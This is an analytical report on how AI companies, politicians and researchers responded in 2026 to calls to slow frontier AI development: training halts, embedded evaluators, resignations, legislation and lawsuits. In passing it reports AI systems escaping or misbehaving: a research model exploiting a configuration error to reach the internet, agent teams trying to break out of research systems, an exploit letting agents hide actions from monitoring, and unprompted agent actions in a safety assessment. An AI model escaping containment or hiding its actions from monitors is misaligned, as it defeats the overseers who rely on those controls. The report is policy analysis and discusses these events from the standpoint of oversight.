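OpenAI also returned quickly to building stronger models. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Ten days later it began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes this model as more powerful than Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a decision that looks hasty because its testers couldn't say whether the model was safe.

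Around 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but it still stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The first halt clearly hadn't been long enough to find every flaw.

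The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They discovered it in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

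### Support for Amodei's call, and what came of it

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. On 6 September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. According to NDTV, he also said that companies might need to slow down voluntarily until common safety standards existed.

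Amodei was therefore joining an existing discussion when he published his call for pacing on 12 September. Several rivals backed him almost at once. Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct. The Indian Express reports that Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but Amodei and Altman had not.

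Companies then carried out the part of the plan that they could manage alone.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same for OpenAI |
| By early October | Anthropic names Accenture as its first embedded evaluator |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that it has started giving a METR team employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
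| Around the end of November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks |

Getting outside evaluators into a company within about five weeks is fast by any regulator's standards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, outsiders with deep access can review the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio.

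The choice of Accenture shows what can go wrong when companies design their own oversight. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have been business partners since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job honestly, but it has more to lose by annoying Anthropic than METR does.

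OpenAI's version is weaker still. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the company's agreements because they are voluntary and he thinks the partners are credible. But he argues that they don't give assessors the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge.

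The presence of these evaluators doesn't itself slow development, though they might find a reason to slow it. By the end of November, the main measures that had slowed development were Anthropic's six-week delay and its experimental 14-day waiting period, and by Lifland's estimates, they gained a few weeks at most. The rest of Amodei's plan still depends on governments.

### Reasons for carrying on

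Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was the most prominent business leader to object. He spoke at Dreamforce, a technology conference, within a few hours of Amodei's appearance on the same stage. He urged the industry to run as fast as it could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He told CBS News that going fast shouldn't mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

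Huang told CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasts this with his earlier remark that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. But Huang's position may have changed less than the headline suggests. According to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, he was still saying on 14 September that companies could pause voluntarily if they felt that way, though he objected to governments forcing them to.

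Huang had a financial reason to object, because a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, according to NDTV's *“Hoax”: Nvidia CEO Puts Trump on Phone While Downplaying Dangers Of AI*. Still, people might get useful products sooner without a slowdown, and he is right that speed and safety don't always conflict. But the July hack happened during testing, before release, so a promise not to release unsafe products wouldn't have prevented it.

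President Trump phoned Huang during a conference on 14 September and called the fears about AI "a hoax". He suggested that China or political opponents might be benefiting from them. He conceded that the government had to act prudently, but not by stopping an industry. Fifteen days later he signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The warnings may have contributed to that, but the accord did not call for companies to slow their work.

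Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". He and Amodei both see an urgent danger, but Amodei worries about losing control of AI and Bessent about China building it first. Convincing someone that advanced AI will arrive soon could therefore make them want to speed up its development.

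Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first concern is a serious argument for continuing when a replacement would come quickly and behave worse. However, people at every company can make this argument about the others, so it isn't evidence of which company is more careful.

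OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice between July and October, and between the pauses it released Astra and solved a Millennium Prize problem. This was a small test of how quickly a company loses its place by stopping. OpenAI could evidently pause for about two weeks without losing its place. Nobody has tried a six-month pause, which would last longer than most companies' leads.

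Anthropic continued to improve its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, by METR's estimate. The company's essay calling for a slowdown came about a month into METR's assessment, and ETV Bharat's headline contrasted that call with the company's pace. Most of the acceleration came before the essay, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic sped up after calling for a slowdown.

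Anthropic did not break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training, and the only step he committed the company to taking alone was to admit evaluators. But he had also written that "we must slow the pace", and Anthropic did not delay a pretraining run until about eleven weeks later. METR's measurements show no immediate change in Anthropic's own speed.

The same complaint came up in November, when Meta's Alexandr Wang called on the industry to depart from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

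### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake.

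Coxon's complaint was mostly about the future, so his resignation doesn't prove present misconduct. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes looked like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

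Some senior colleagues agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and announced three days after Coxon's post that he had left too, to hold AI companies accountable. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

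On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Whether this helps depends partly on who goes. Someone like Coxon was making a company's models more capable, while someone like Benton was trying to make them safe, and the company may not find anyone as good to replace a person like Benton. But former employees can lobby, testify and criticise more freely, and a company that fears losing its best researchers has a reason to listen to them while they are still there.

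Politicians responded to Coxon's post within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post but gave other reasons for writing it, and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon probably did more to draw public attention than to change what the companies were already considering.

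The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped in February its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they widely agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but agree much less about what it should do.

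### Trying to force a slowdown

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Yassamin Ansari said in November that Congress couldn't wait until 2027, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it had "maybe a year" to act.

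By early December the bill had not become law. It could still be useful if an emergency changed enough minds, because in 2001 and 2008 Congress moved fastest when officials had already worked out much of the text or the ideas behind it. The bill's breadth could be a drawback in that case, because legislators who agreed on an emergency pause might not agree on a permanent ban or a new department, and would have to separate the parts with little time left.

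On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

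A lawsuit is attractive to people who think there is little time, because a judge can order a halt without waiting for a new law. But a court would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, and appeals could outlast the time the plaintiffs think is left. The case could also lead company lawyers to discourage executives from giving warnings, since plaintiffs could use those warnings against them.

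### What individuals have done

The most widely read appeal to ordinary people came in February from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up and invests in the field. He compared that month to February 2020, when most people were still ignoring the coronavirus. He described telling an AI what software he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to find the software finished. He wrote that lawyers, accountants and doctors would go through the same thing within one to five years, and probably sooner. He thought people who had tried only the free tools underestimated AI, which kept them from preparing.

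Twyman reposted the essay in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure* and gave its total as 82 million views. The figure measures only attention. One person can account for several views, and someone who scrolls past the first paragraph counts as much as someone who changes careers after reading it.

Nearly all the other evidence here about individual reactions is anecdotal. Shumer wrote of a managing partner at a large law firm who spends hours a day using AI because it works, and who expects it to be able to do most of his job before long if it keeps improving at this rate. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport attacked the companies after Coxon resigned, and his readers' comments were mostly bleak. One reader was appalled but felt powerless and asked how individuals could mobilise. Another, a creative worker, had been angry for a year and a half.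 A third saw no way to avoid a disaster. A fourth was calmer, because clients were happy for AI to make the work more efficient but still wanted to talk to a person.

Comments under an angry blog post show that some people have given up hope, but not how many, because the commenters aren't typical of the public. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. This is one journalist's impression, but it matches the fear research, in which people responded better when a warning came with something they could do.

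The best-documented career changes are resignations. Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs because of what they expected from advanced AI. Both were specialists with rare skills who worked inside AI companies, so their choices are weak evidence of what a nurse or a student would do.

Measuring how Shumer's essay affected ordinary lives would require records from before and after it appeared. Suppose applications to law schools fell by 5 percent in the following year. Some people might have decided against law because of the essay, but others might have seen fewer job advertisements or found the fees too high. Researchers could compare law with a subject that AI seems less likely to affect, such as nursing, and ask applicants why they chose their subject. A rise in savings would be as hard to interpret, because people also save more when they expect a recession. Even if the essay's readers were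 more anxious than other people, the essay might not be the cause, since anxious people may be more likely to read alarming essays.

People can judge a life decision by how much they would lose if they were wrong about the date. Someone who spends a few evenings learning to use AI tools loses very little if Shumer's prediction is ten years too early, but a student who abandons a medical degree because of it could lose a career.

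### The charge that companies profit from urgency

Many people suspect that AI companies frighten the public to sell their products, since a machine that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares on the stock market when their leaders called for a slowdown. Quartz had interpreted an essay that Amodei published in January as partly a "positioning statement".

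Some people also suspect that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. Amodei mentions in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of this. A start-up that can rent chips might still be unable to pay for a legal department that specialises in AI safety.

The companies' lobbying gives critics some support. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. These efforts are good evidence of inconsistency, but they fit the theory of regulatory capture poorly, because the expense of mandatory audits would burden smaller rivals. OpenAI may prefer voluntary audits because it can set their terms.

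The main reply to the charge of hype is that people with much less to gain say similar things. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too. METR did its assessment for free and found that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration, which a company exaggerating its progress to impress investors would be unlikely to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported the 19 unprompted actions that AI agents took during a safety assessment.

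This reply is convincing about what AI does now, but it is much weaker support for a 10 percent chance of extinction, which no evaluator can measure. The witnesses are also not completely independent of the companies. METR depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models, and many departing researchers learned to think about AI risk from the colleagues they left. Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but Coxon could still be wrong.

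Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the companies are sincere but wrong. He agrees that some agents are dangerous, namely those that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on their actions. But he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He guesses that the companies pursue them out of a quasi-religious faith in technology, and says they could stop with almost no effect on their expected revenue. That last claim seems doubtful, because the ability to work for a long time without supervision would also make an agent useful for research or office work.

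A company can benefit from a warning that is accurate, so what it does at its own expense is a better guide to whether it believes what it says. By that standard, OpenAI's halts and expensive monitoring count in its favour, and its lobbying against mandatory audits counts against it.

### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of urgency

Alarming messages from insiders do not seem to cause a reaction reliably, since earlier ones did not. Four posts on X received very different numbers of views.

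| Post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer's essay | February 2026 | 82 million |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Leike had written that safety was taking second place to products, and Sharma had written that the world was in peril. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's case differed mainly in its timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Politicians whose voters were already angry with the industry had a reason to take up Coxon's warning.

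That explanation is somewhat convincing for the politicians, but the backlash was only beginning in the month when Shumer's essay spread widely and Sharma's resignation didn't. Shumer wrote about readers' own jobs, which may have helped, and luck may have helped too. Lichtenberg describes research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start when one early post happens to catch on, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

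The companies' decisions have just as many possible causes. Between July and November they dealt with a serious hacking incident, a rapid series of new capabilities, staff who were resigning or signing letters, planned share sales, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and an approaching election. Any of these could have persuaded an executive to admit evaluators or delay a training run. Nobody can observe what the same company would have done in those months without the sense that time was running out.

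OpenAI's halts come closest to a clean comparison, because the company published how it allocated computing power before and after each restriction. Training fell sharply after 20 July, and work on Astra fell again after 7 August. But neither restriction reflected a change in how much time anyone thought was left, since OpenAI imposed the first after agents broke into its systems and the second after evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.
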